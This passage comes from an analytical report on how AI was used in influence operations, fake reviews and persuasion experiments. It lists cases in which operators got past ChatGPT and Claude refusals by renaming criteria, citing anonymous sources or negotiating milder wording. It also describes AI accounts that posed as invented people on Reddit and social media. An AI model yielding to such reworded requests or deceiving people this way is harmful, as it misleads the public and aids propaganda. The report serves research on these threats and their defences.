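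In the other campaign, "Bogus Bylines", Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few views or replies.

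One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without prior review. Others appeared in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that has since removed their author pages. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets, which would have been much harder for them a few years ago. He thought the Russians in "Dark Clark" were mainly using AI to avoid work.

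Both uses fit the cheap-labour view. OpenAI says both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, but "used AI to make some of the workflows easier".

### What refusals prevented

ChatGPT and Claude refused some of the work in these operations, but the operators usually found another way to continue.

| Request | What the model did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | ChatGPT refused | The campaign apparently went ahead without it |
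| Write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying | ChatGPT refused | OpenAI doesn't describe a replacement |
| Name real people as militants in the Central African Republic | Claude refused | The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
| Score the radio station's staff by their politics | Claude objected to the political weighting | The operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring |
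| Write a false dossier for the Malaysian platform | Claude identified it as political defamation | The operator negotiated milder wording |
| Invent large numbers of personas for the Syrian recruitment operation | Claude refused | The operator still got help with recruiting individuals |

The Takaichi case shows how little a refusal can achieve when an operator has other models and plenty of staff. In October 2025, shortly before Takaichi became prime minister, a user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit her, and it refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found small numbers of posts with the campaign's hashtag on several platforms. The campaign's most-viewed image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and the videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had at most four views each.

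Doing without ChatGPT may still have made the campaign slightly worse. In November, accounts posting the same images began to use a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese, which a good translation model might have suggested at the start. According to the user, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. These removals probably did more to limit its reach than the hashtag's wording did.

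Refusals were more useful when they kept a model from causing direct harm. Claude declined to name people as militants for an operator who wanted the security forces to act against them. An accusation that names no one is still propaganda, but it's less likely to get a particular person arrested. Claude also declined to help with covert interrogation in the Syrian operation.

Models have more difficulty with requests that seem ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, that could be innocent or part of an abuse. Much of the work in these 18 operations was of this kind. A request to translate an article into Argentinian Spanish doesn't show that several fake accounts are waiting to praise it. A model's warnings can also be easy to remove. When Claude marked some claims as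 unverified for a Russian state media operator, the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

The companies can look at a user's whole pattern of activity and ban the account. This stopped LKM's network before it had built an audience, and it exposed operations that depended on secrecy. But banned users can return or move to another company. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service, and the operator in Bangladesh had rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

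The published cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are, because someone who gives up after a refusal never runs an operation for the companies to investigate. Nobody knows how many people have given up this way.

### How much of the tailoring was personal

The operations with the highest ratings mostly tailored their content to a country or language.

| Operation | Finest tailoring or profiling | Breakout category |
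|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark" | Country or region | Five |
| Central African radio | Country | Four |
| "Trolling Stone" | Country and dialect | Four (low end) |
| "No Bell" | Country | Four (low end) |
| "Fish Food" | Language | Three (top end) |
| Iranian state-linked groups | Language | Three |
| Bangladesh pipeline | Rural supporters of one party | Three |
| Emirati operation | Files on individuals | Three |
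| International Burke Institute | Language | Three (low end) |
| LKM's invented news sites | Country and political leaning | Two |
| Malaysian platform | Constituency | Two |
| Iranian exiles' shared agent | Files on individuals and private conversations | Two |
| Two Chinese campaigns about American technology | Language and invented social groups | One |
| Kenyan tweets | Country | One |

The scale misses private persuasion, so these ratings aren't evidence that fine tailoring makes a campaign less effective. The ratings also depend heavily on whether an operator could get into a news outlet or on the radio. For comparison, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first such report, in 2024, rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

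Only three of the 18 operations clearly collected detailed information about individuals to influence, discredit or intimidate them: the Chinese campaign against dissidents, the Iranian exiles' agent and the Emirati operation. Only the exiles' agent is known to have used a model for long private conversations with its targets. None of the published evidence shows an influence operation fitting a message to the recipient's personality or way of writing. The exiles' psychological dossiers suggest they may have wanted to do this, and the Syrian recruitment case shows that an operator can turn a personal profile into a message.

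If personal tailoring were common among the operations the companies caught, the companies' reports should describe more of it. Anthropic chooses its most notable and novel cases to report, and a campaign that tailored messages to the personalities of thousands of people would qualify. The investigators can also see operators drafting private messages, which the public can't.

But the companies can't see what operators do with models run on the operators' own machines. The Chinese teams, whose campaign was the best staffed in these reports, reportedly used such models for profiling, so outsiders know little about how they used AI to tailor their approach to individual targets.

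Propagandists may also neglect personal tailoring, even if it works, because their managers count posts. Managers in several of these operations wanted numbers they could check, such as 20 posts a day from each account, batches of 50 tweets or a total of 50,000 posts. A worker judged this way has little reason to spend time on a message for one person, especially when nobody can tell whether it changed that person's mind.

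## Fake reviews and emotional posts written by chatbots

A fraudster can write a message just for Ana, the fictional retired nurse, but a review or forum post has to persuade whoever reads it. Suppose Ana is shopping for walking boots. A chatbot's review that says "Comfortable, true to size" is machine-written but doesn't appeal to emotion. A chatbot's review about a widow who slipped in the boots and lay on a hillside for hours does, because someone chose the story to frighten readers. If a chatbot on the shop's website detected that Ana sounded anxious and changed its tone, it would be adapting to her emotion.

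No documented case of fake reviews shows a chatbot adapting to a reader's feelings. A chatbot needs some response from the reader to adapt, and a published review is the same for everyone. The closest real examples are the chatbots used in romance fraud, which talk to one person at a time.

### Whether anyone can spot a generated review

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Amazon customers had written half of them, and OpenAI's o1 model had written the rest, using product details and instructions based on how real customers write. The participants judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about what they would have scored by guessing. They accepted 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the fake ones as real. Participants who felt surer of their answers did no better.

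The participants distrusted praise. They caught more of the fakes among reviews with high star ratings, but also wrongly rejected more of the real ones. Fake complaints were therefore more likely to pass as real than fake praise, which would help someone attacking a competitor.

Seven language models did no better than people at telling fake reviews from real ones, scoring between 36% and 50%. One of them, Grok-3, called every review real. The o1 model judged each of its own 25 fakes three times, and in those 75 attempts it recognised a fake only once. The models dated from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test also used only 25 fakes, all from one model. The researchers had studied thousands of real reviews before writing their instructions, so a careless fraudster's fakes might be easier to spot.

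Software trained for the task can do much better, at least on familiar material. *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) describes a detector trained on machine-written Google reviews of businesses. On similar reviews, it scored 99.98% on a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms. Its performance dropped on an outside collection of Reddit posts, news and film reviews. A platform's detector could therefore miss many new fakes even if it was excellent at catching last year's.

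Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not reliably identify fake reviews, because a customer who writes poor English may ask ChatGPT to word a true complaint, and a person can invent praise without any software. AI wording is also becoming too common to be suspicious in itself. In a July 2026 sample of web pages, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in over a third of those dating from after ChatGPT's release. Review sites differ in how they treat AI-written text. Yelp requires reviewers to write their own text, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*

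Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need to check whether the reviewer bought the product. That would make fake reviews more expensive, since the fraudster would have to buy something or pay a customer, but it wouldn't stop a seller from paying real buyers for praise.

### How common they are and who profits

Fake reviews were common before chatbots. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government study estimating that at least a tenth of product reviews on third-party shopping sites were probably fake, most of them positive. Sellers profit from false praise, competitors can profit from false complaints, and brokers sell reviews to businesses. McGraw Hill's *Fake Online Reviews Become More Common With AI* (2025) describes this trade and a study of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. The study classed more than 10 million of them, or about 14%, as fake, a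 figure that covers all fakes, whether written by people or chatbots.

The platforms' own totals also count only the reviews they caught, so a rise could mean more fraud or better detection. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that in 2024 Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews, and Google blocked or removed 240 million reviews that broke its policies. Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, removed about 4.5 million, or 7% of its total.

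*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) gives its estimate in the title. Spero's company, Pangram, sells software that detects AI writing, so it benefits if people think the problem is serious, although 3% is not a very alarming figure. The estimate doesn't show how many of those reviews came from honest customers who used AI to help with the wording.

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for the effects of AI without trying to recognise its writing. They collected 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 and chose ten dates on which OpenAI had released a model or cut its prices. They then compared reviews from the week before each date with those from the week after. Trustpilot marks a review as verified when it can link it to a confirmed transaction or experience. If fraudsters were using the new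 models, unverified reviews should have changed after these dates, while verified ones should have stayed much the same.

Unverified reviews became slightly harsher. Relative to verified ones, their share of one-star ratings rose by 0.34 percentage points, their share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points, and their average rating fell by 0.017 of a star. If the rise in one-star ratings were spread evenly over the roughly 560,000 unverified reviews from those ten weeks, it would amount to about 1,900 extra one-star reviews.

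Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that businesses used AI to attack competitors. They acknowledge that Trustpilot may instead remove fake praise more effectively than fake complaints, leaving mainly the complaints to be counted. They call their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out fakes that Trustpilot had already removed and any use of AI that didn't change in those weeks.

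The effect came from new models, not price cuts, which makes sense because the price was already trivial. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $0.002 for 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. An average Trustpilot review has 33 words, or about 45 tokens, so a thousand reviews would have cost about nine cents, plus a little for the instructions. A fraudster would hardly notice a drop to five cents but might notice better writing from a new model.

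Other details fit the explanation less well. The researchers expected AI to make reviews more alike, but found no significant change in their similarity or length. On two of the ten dates, the only new models were for live conversation, which a writer of fake reviews would have little reason to use. The study is fairly good evidence that unverified reviews turned harsher when new models appeared, but weaker evidence that competitors wrote the extra complaints.

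The change was largest for businesses with the fewest and the most reviews. A fake review moves the average rating more when a business has few reviews. If a plumber has ten five-star reviews, one fake one-star review lowers the average from 5 to 4.64, while a company with a thousand five-star reviews would drop only to 4.996. None of these studies measured whether customers went elsewhere as a result, so the harm can't be estimated from them.

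All the reviews in this research were at most written by machine or meant to stir emotion in the ordinary way, as an angry complaint does to put people off. Nobody has shown that fraudsters profiled the readers.

### The case against Rytr

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to stop one supplier of machine-written reviews. In September 2024, it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, of treating consumers unfairly and giving subscribers the means to deceive shoppers by offering a function that generated customer reviews. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the complaint alleged that the tool often added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. Subscribers could generate unlimited reviews, and the FTC argued that the only likely use of the function was to post fakes. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 an order banned it from offering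 any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

The FTC reversed this a year later, on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). The vote was 2–0, according to the FTC. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original case, was by then the commission's chairman. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the commission was to review past orders and drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

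The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons for its decision. The original complaint said some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it didn't allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any deceptive use. It also conceded that an honest customer could use the tool to produce a first draft and then edit it. Ferguson had argued that the complaint's reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and anything else that might help someone create a false advertisement.

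The pencil comparison is limited, because a pencil doesn't make up product details that its user never mentioned. An honest customer would also have little need for a thousand reviews. But the FTC is right that the complaint covered only the writing of reviews.

Fake reviews remain illegal despite the reversal. The FTC's rule against them took effect in October 2024 and, according to ABC News, allows it to fine businesses and individuals. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) says the commission also sent companies a letter stressing that they must comply. The law firm sees enforcement shifting from toolmakers to the people who publish fakes. That is fairer to toolmakers with honest customers, but it makes enforcement harder because investigators must first find whoever posted under a dozen invented names, a step they didn't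 need with Rytr.

### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. Their experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing profiling and generated text together on people who didn't know they were in a study.

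The team's anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how it worked. For each post, the researchers chose one of three approaches at random:

- In the generic approach, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised approach, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments. It inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, and the models used these guesses in their replies.
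- In the "community aligned" approach, a specially trained version of GPT-4o imitated replies that had won deltas in the past.

Each time, the system drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best. The researchers said they checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted.

Many of the replies included an invented life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed, in a discussion of sexual violence against men, to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Another account claimed to be a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, another a worker at a domestic violence shelter, and another a trauma counsellor.

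These stories were meant to evoke emotions such as sympathy, but the experiment did not test whether a chatbot can adapt to a reader's emotion. The profiles covered demographics and politics, not moods, and the draft mentions no attempt to detect how anyone felt.

| Approach | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
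| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The draft emphasises that all three approaches far exceeded the human rate of 2.7%. That rate is easy to beat because it includes everyone who replied directly to a post, however casually. But the draft also compares the AI with experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, and the personalised replies had a higher success rate than 98% of them.

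Profiling contributed very little of this, as personalised replies did only 1.2 points better than generic ones. With about 160 posts for each approach, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points worse to 10 points better. The result fits the small gains from tailoring in most laboratory experiments, but it's too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. The draft also gives no accuracy rate for the inferred traits, so inaccurate profiles could partly explain the small difference.

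The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that later disappeared from the forum, so these figures cover only 478. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. But the missing posts can't explain the whole advantage over the human rate. The published percentages imply about 70 deltas, so even if no reply to a missing post had won one, the overall rate would be 6.6%.

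The invented identities are a more serious problem for the comparison with people. Reddit later let the moderators release the AI's comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used another language model to classify all 1,532 of them. Of these, 42.9% claimed an identity or personal background, and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience. Human commenters can lie too, but most presumably draw on their real lives, whereas the AI could claim to be a survivor in one discussion and a teacher in the next. Some of its success may therefore have come from inventing a suitable background for each argument rather than from arguing better.

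Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 46.1% of the comments targeted an identity, but this is a poor measure of personal tailoring because their examples include passing references to teenagers and American tourists, which a generic reply might also contain. The released comments are not labelled by approach, so nobody outside the team can check whether personalised replies used the profiles or whether false identities won more deltas.

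It's also unclear how well deltas measure persuasion. People come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, and they may award a delta for a good point without changing how they vote or what they do. Nobody asked them again a month later to see whether any change had lasted. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* adds that the researchers didn't control for trolls and other bots, so some of the accounts that seemed to change their minds may have been bots.

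A later field experiment suggests that the setting of r/changemyview mattered a great deal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave some participants a chatbot that subtly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The accounts on r/changemyview hid that they were chatbots but openly tried to persuade people, so their success is weak evidence that a chatbot could slip propaganda into Ana's chats about her walking club.

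### Why the results were never properly published

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling people would have made the study impossible. The university first responded that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, and that suppressing it would be disproportionate.

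Critics objected that nobody had agreed to take part, and that the researchers had profiled people and lied to them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University pointed to the damage to the forum, since people may stop debating there if they suspect they are arguing with a machine.

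Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This advice wasn't binding. According to Pursuit, the committee had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised replies without asking for approval again. In their instructions to the profiling model, the researchers also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

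Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands. The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter reviews. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised again and permanently stopped using the data. That left only the short draft, which names no authors and describes the experiment as still under way.

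The researchers could justify, at most, hiding the AI from individual users for a while, because people who know they are talking to an AI may react differently. They could still have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. The moderators might have refused, but then the researchers would have had reason to find another setting. The research question also didn't require anyone to pose as a rape survivor. Without the false identities, the experiment would have done less harm and shown more clearly whether the AI's arguments were better.

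### Personas for hire

Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients. Anthropic made the case public in 2025. Claude wrote the accounts' content and decided whether each one should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on the client's political aims. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones in several countries. Anthropic thought the content resembled that of state campaigns but couldn't confirm that a government was involved.

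Each account had its own political persona and could reply in several languages. According to the AI Incident Database's *Claude AI Abused in Influence-as-a-Service Operations and Campaigns* (2025), the operators favored moderate messages and long-term contact over posts that might go viral. This resembles the patient infiltration that Schroeder and colleagues warn about, but on a much smaller scale.

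Claude reacted to what people posted, so the service did more than write text in bulk. But Claude chose its reactions based on political content, and neither source on the case describes it reading people's moods. Contact with tens of thousands of accounts also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind or even noticed.

### "Hot and aggressive" news for rural Bangladesh

In September 2026, Anthropic exposed a false-news pipeline run by one person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh. The operator openly sought to stir up emotion, wanting stories that were "hot and aggressive" and written simply "so even village people understand". The operator aimed them at rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, especially those who could not read well. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the work.

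A program asked Claude for text in fixed batches, each with 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions of images for another model to draw. The operator generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. Other software turned the text into audio and video for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, so people could follow the news without reading.

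This is the clearest case here of text written to appeal to an emotion. The operator tailored the text to a group's loyalties and reading ability but had no profiles of individual viewers. The videos also could not adapt to viewers' reactions, because the operator's software scheduled YouTube uploads a month ahead.

The operator boasted in internal messages that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on several channels and profiles, but no sign that they had reached a wider audience. It doesn't report how viewers responded, so it's unclear whether the stories made them angry or whether existing supporters of the party needed persuading.

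## Whether machine-written campaigns reach and change anyone

Nobody has published a count of the people who saw the Bangladeshi operator's false news or believed it. A full account of a campaign would cover five stages: output (what the campaign publishes), exposure (how many real people see it), engagement (how many of them click, share or reply), belief (whether they change their minds) and behaviour (whether they then act differently, for example by voting for someone else).

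Suppose Ana, the fictional retired nurse, leaves an angry comment under one of an operator's hundred posts. An investigator can count the posts, and the platform can count her view and comment, but neither can tell whether the post changed her opinion or will affect her vote.

### Where most of the evidence stops

Output is the easiest stage of a campaign to document. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes AI-generated content as nearly standard in many of the threats the company tracks. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta finds AI in almost every influence network it disrupts.

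Meta estimated that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Iran-linked network's fake meme accounts on Instagram. It called the network's reach "moderate" and the engagement "meaningful but limited". The operators also wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose working together, without success. The follower count doesn't show whether the memes changed anyone's opinion.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites an estimate that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, reached 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 American election. Researchers still debate what effect this had.

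Experiments measure belief, often within minutes, but not whether real campaigns reach people. Wardle (2026) notes that research on using language models to correct false beliefs has also mostly measured short-term changes in attitude. Very few studies connect a real campaign's reach to a change in belief.

### One propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site until December 2023, when the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the site in *Generative propaganda* to see what happens when a real propaganda outlet adopts a language model.

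Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, changing little except the name of the source. From then on, the operators used a model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media, with the slant they wanted. The researchers could date the change because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that named GPT-3.

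The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during an earlier, busier period. They used that period for comparison because output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, and comparing with those months would have made the increase look larger.

To measure the range of topics, they used software to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each topic's share. An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and the score rises as topics are mixed more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

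Wack and colleagues take this as evidence that the site covered more topics, but the measure describes the mix of topics within each article, so a site with one article on each of 28 topics would score 0. The change in sources is better evidence. The site had previously needed articles that already suited its politics, but with the model it could translate Russian articles or add a slant to mainstream ones. Coverage of guns and crime also increased, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

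To compare persuasiveness, the researchers selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

The older articles mostly came from established partisan outlets, so the model was matching professional writing. The site got more text without a clear loss of persuasiveness, which supports the cheap-labour view. But the operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff, and the study didn't measure how many people read the site.

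The extra output may also have contributed little to the site's greatest success, a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it. The operators had crafted such stories carefully, and the researchers think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine.

### What drives reach

"Fish Food", the operation that supplied text to the Russian Rybar network, is the clearest example of how much a message's reach depends on the account that posts it. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets at once, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827.

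The tweets had different wording, so this wasn't a controlled test. Still, wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 to 1 between texts from the same batch.

Propagandists can also reach a news outlet's existing audience by placing stories there. NPR reports that in the Russian and Iranian operations OpenAI exposed in October 2026, campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. Fake news sites start without an audience, and CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* describes a long-running Kremlin campaign that made such sites with AI but did not reach many people.

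Better text may also fail to increase reach because, according to Meta, its systems look for suspicious behaviour and technical traces, which can expose a fake account however well written its posts are. Meta has an interest in presenting its defences as effective, but it also warns that this advantage may not last. It found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably so that they could age before use. Operators who buy established accounts may get past some of these defences.

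### What it costs to persuade one person

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with ordinary campaign adverts by estimating the cost per person persuaded. It divides the cost of reaching someone by the chance of persuading them.

Two survey experiments with 10,417 people measured persuasion. In the first, participants either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video. Both argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. Claude was no more persuasive when it posed as a human. In the second experiment, a newer version of Claude had no consistent advantage over real campaign adverts on three issues.

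The researchers calculated from the 5-point effect that a campaign needs 20 conversations to persuade one person. They then tried three ways of finding people willing to talk.

| How the researchers found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta, with no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Adverts on Meta, offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

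Running the chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation, or $1 per persuaded person. Nearly all the remaining cost came from finding people and getting them to talk.

For traditional methods, the researchers considered YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals put the price at about $50 per 1,000 showings, or 5 cents each. Participants in the experiment had to watch the video attentively, so its effect would be smaller in real life. Twelve experts estimated how much of the effect would remain. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which reduces the effect to 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000 viewers. At 5 cents a viewer, each persuaded person costs $100.

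The comparison doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper, because its assumptions favour them. It assumes that adverts lose 99% of their experimental effect and that the chatbot loses none. If adverts kept 14% of their effect, as the median expert estimated, they would cost about $7 per persuaded person. They become cheaper than even the $48 method if they keep more than about 2%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's real-world effect, partly because people recruited through Meta seemed less engaged than those from Prolific.

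A "persuaded voter" in this model is someone who changed their opinion on one policy. The researchers didn't check whether anyone voted differently. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the published version of the paper gives almost the same range, $48 to $75.

### Why adverts still scale better

Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. If a campaign talked to all of them, it would persuade about 5,500 people. Meta has far more users, but few of them want to discuss politics with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing it to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000. This estimate could be too high, because people tend to respond better to invitations from a university.

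A month of YouTube adverts would reach about 42 million people and persuade 21,000, on the lowest expert estimate. The total is lower than the chatbot's, but the rate is higher, at 500 per million viewers compared with about 440. On the median estimate, the adverts would persuade 7,000 per million. Adverts scale better because viewers don't have to agree to take part.

Suppose a campaign shows Meta users an invitation to talk to its chatbot. In the paid test, the adverts cost about 1.2 cents per person who saw them, and the gift cards cost $2.30 per two-message conversation. If those costs and the 5-point effect stay the same, the result depends on the share of invited users who talk to the chatbot.

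| Share who talk | People persuaded per million who see the invitation | Cost per persuaded person, with payments | Cost per persuaded person, without payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | $281 | $235 |
| 0.9% | 450 | $73 | $27 |
| 5% | 2,500 | $52 | $6 |
| 14% | 7,000 | $49 | $3 |

The last column shows how little the method could cost if people talked without being paid, but the real unpaid test cost $74. At the same advertising price, that cost implies that only about 0.3% of people accepted the invitation. To match the adverts' yield on the median expert estimate, 14% of people would need to talk.

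Better models would increase the number of people persuaded less than higher participation would. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that models from 2025 raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. They measured support immediately afterwards and didn't test recruitment again. If the same relative advantage lasted, the 5-point effect would become about 7.5 points, and the cost per persuaded person would fall to between $32 and $49. At 0.9% participation, the number persuaded would rise from 450 to about 680 per million. Raising participation to 5% would increase it to 2,500 without a better model.

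Voters may also start conversations with chatbots themselves. In a survey cited by Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. They will mostly use chatbots that propagandists don't control, so a propagandist would have to influence what those chatbots find and repeat. Some political groups already advise candidates on how to do this openly.

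### Elections from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, Dark Reading described most of the first five operations that OpenAI exposed as feckless efforts with little impact. The sceptics Simon and Altay saw no AI disaster in that year's elections. Experiments before the 2025 votes in Canada and Poland shifted people's stated voting intentions, but they don't show that any real campaign has done the same.

AI was much more visible in the American midterms of November 2026 than in the 2024 elections. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua. The project thinks the new total is too low because AI use is hard to detect. These figures cover the output of and spending on political adverts, so they don't show whether the adverts persuaded anyone or how much covert campaigns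 used AI.

Researchers met at Georgetown University a few days before the vote to discuss AI and elections. Bode and Groome (2026) write in their account of the meeting, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remain open.

None of these assessments identifies an election that machine-written text decided. This is reasonable evidence against a large, obvious effect, but a shift too small for any of them to detect could decide a close race. Foreign operators may also have been harder to catch in 2026. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening before the midterms.

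### How the gaps bias the picture

An AI company sees only its own users, so its reports undercount operations. They also miss much of what happens after a text leaves the chatbot. A company's findings also depend partly on how it searches. Meta examined requests to its chatbot flagged by a filter for cyber misuse. Nearly 92% involved code for exploiting security flaws, while each social-engineering technique appeared in fewer than 5%. But such a filter would probably not flag a request to translate a friendly message to a fraud victim, so these figures could make social engineering look rarer than it is.

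Operators who run models on their own machines leave no record with an AI company, so published cases make AI use look less common than it is. These cases may also include too much translation and too little profiling or other sinister use, since operators have good reason to move requests that ChatGPT refuses to a private model. The missing share is hard to estimate. OpenAI found that Chinese police strategy emphasised locally run models, but two later campaigns from China still used ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't determine why.

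Successful operations may be more likely to stay hidden, which would make the known ones look weaker than average. Suppose 10 out of 100 operations succeed, and investigators catch 80% of the failures but only 40% of the successes. They would find 72 failures and 4 successes, a success rate of about 5% instead of 10%. Companies may also stop operations before they can build an audience. Detection bias is limited for public propaganda, because more people have a chance to notice a campaign that reaches millions. A chatbot that won over one person in private messages could escape attention much more easily.

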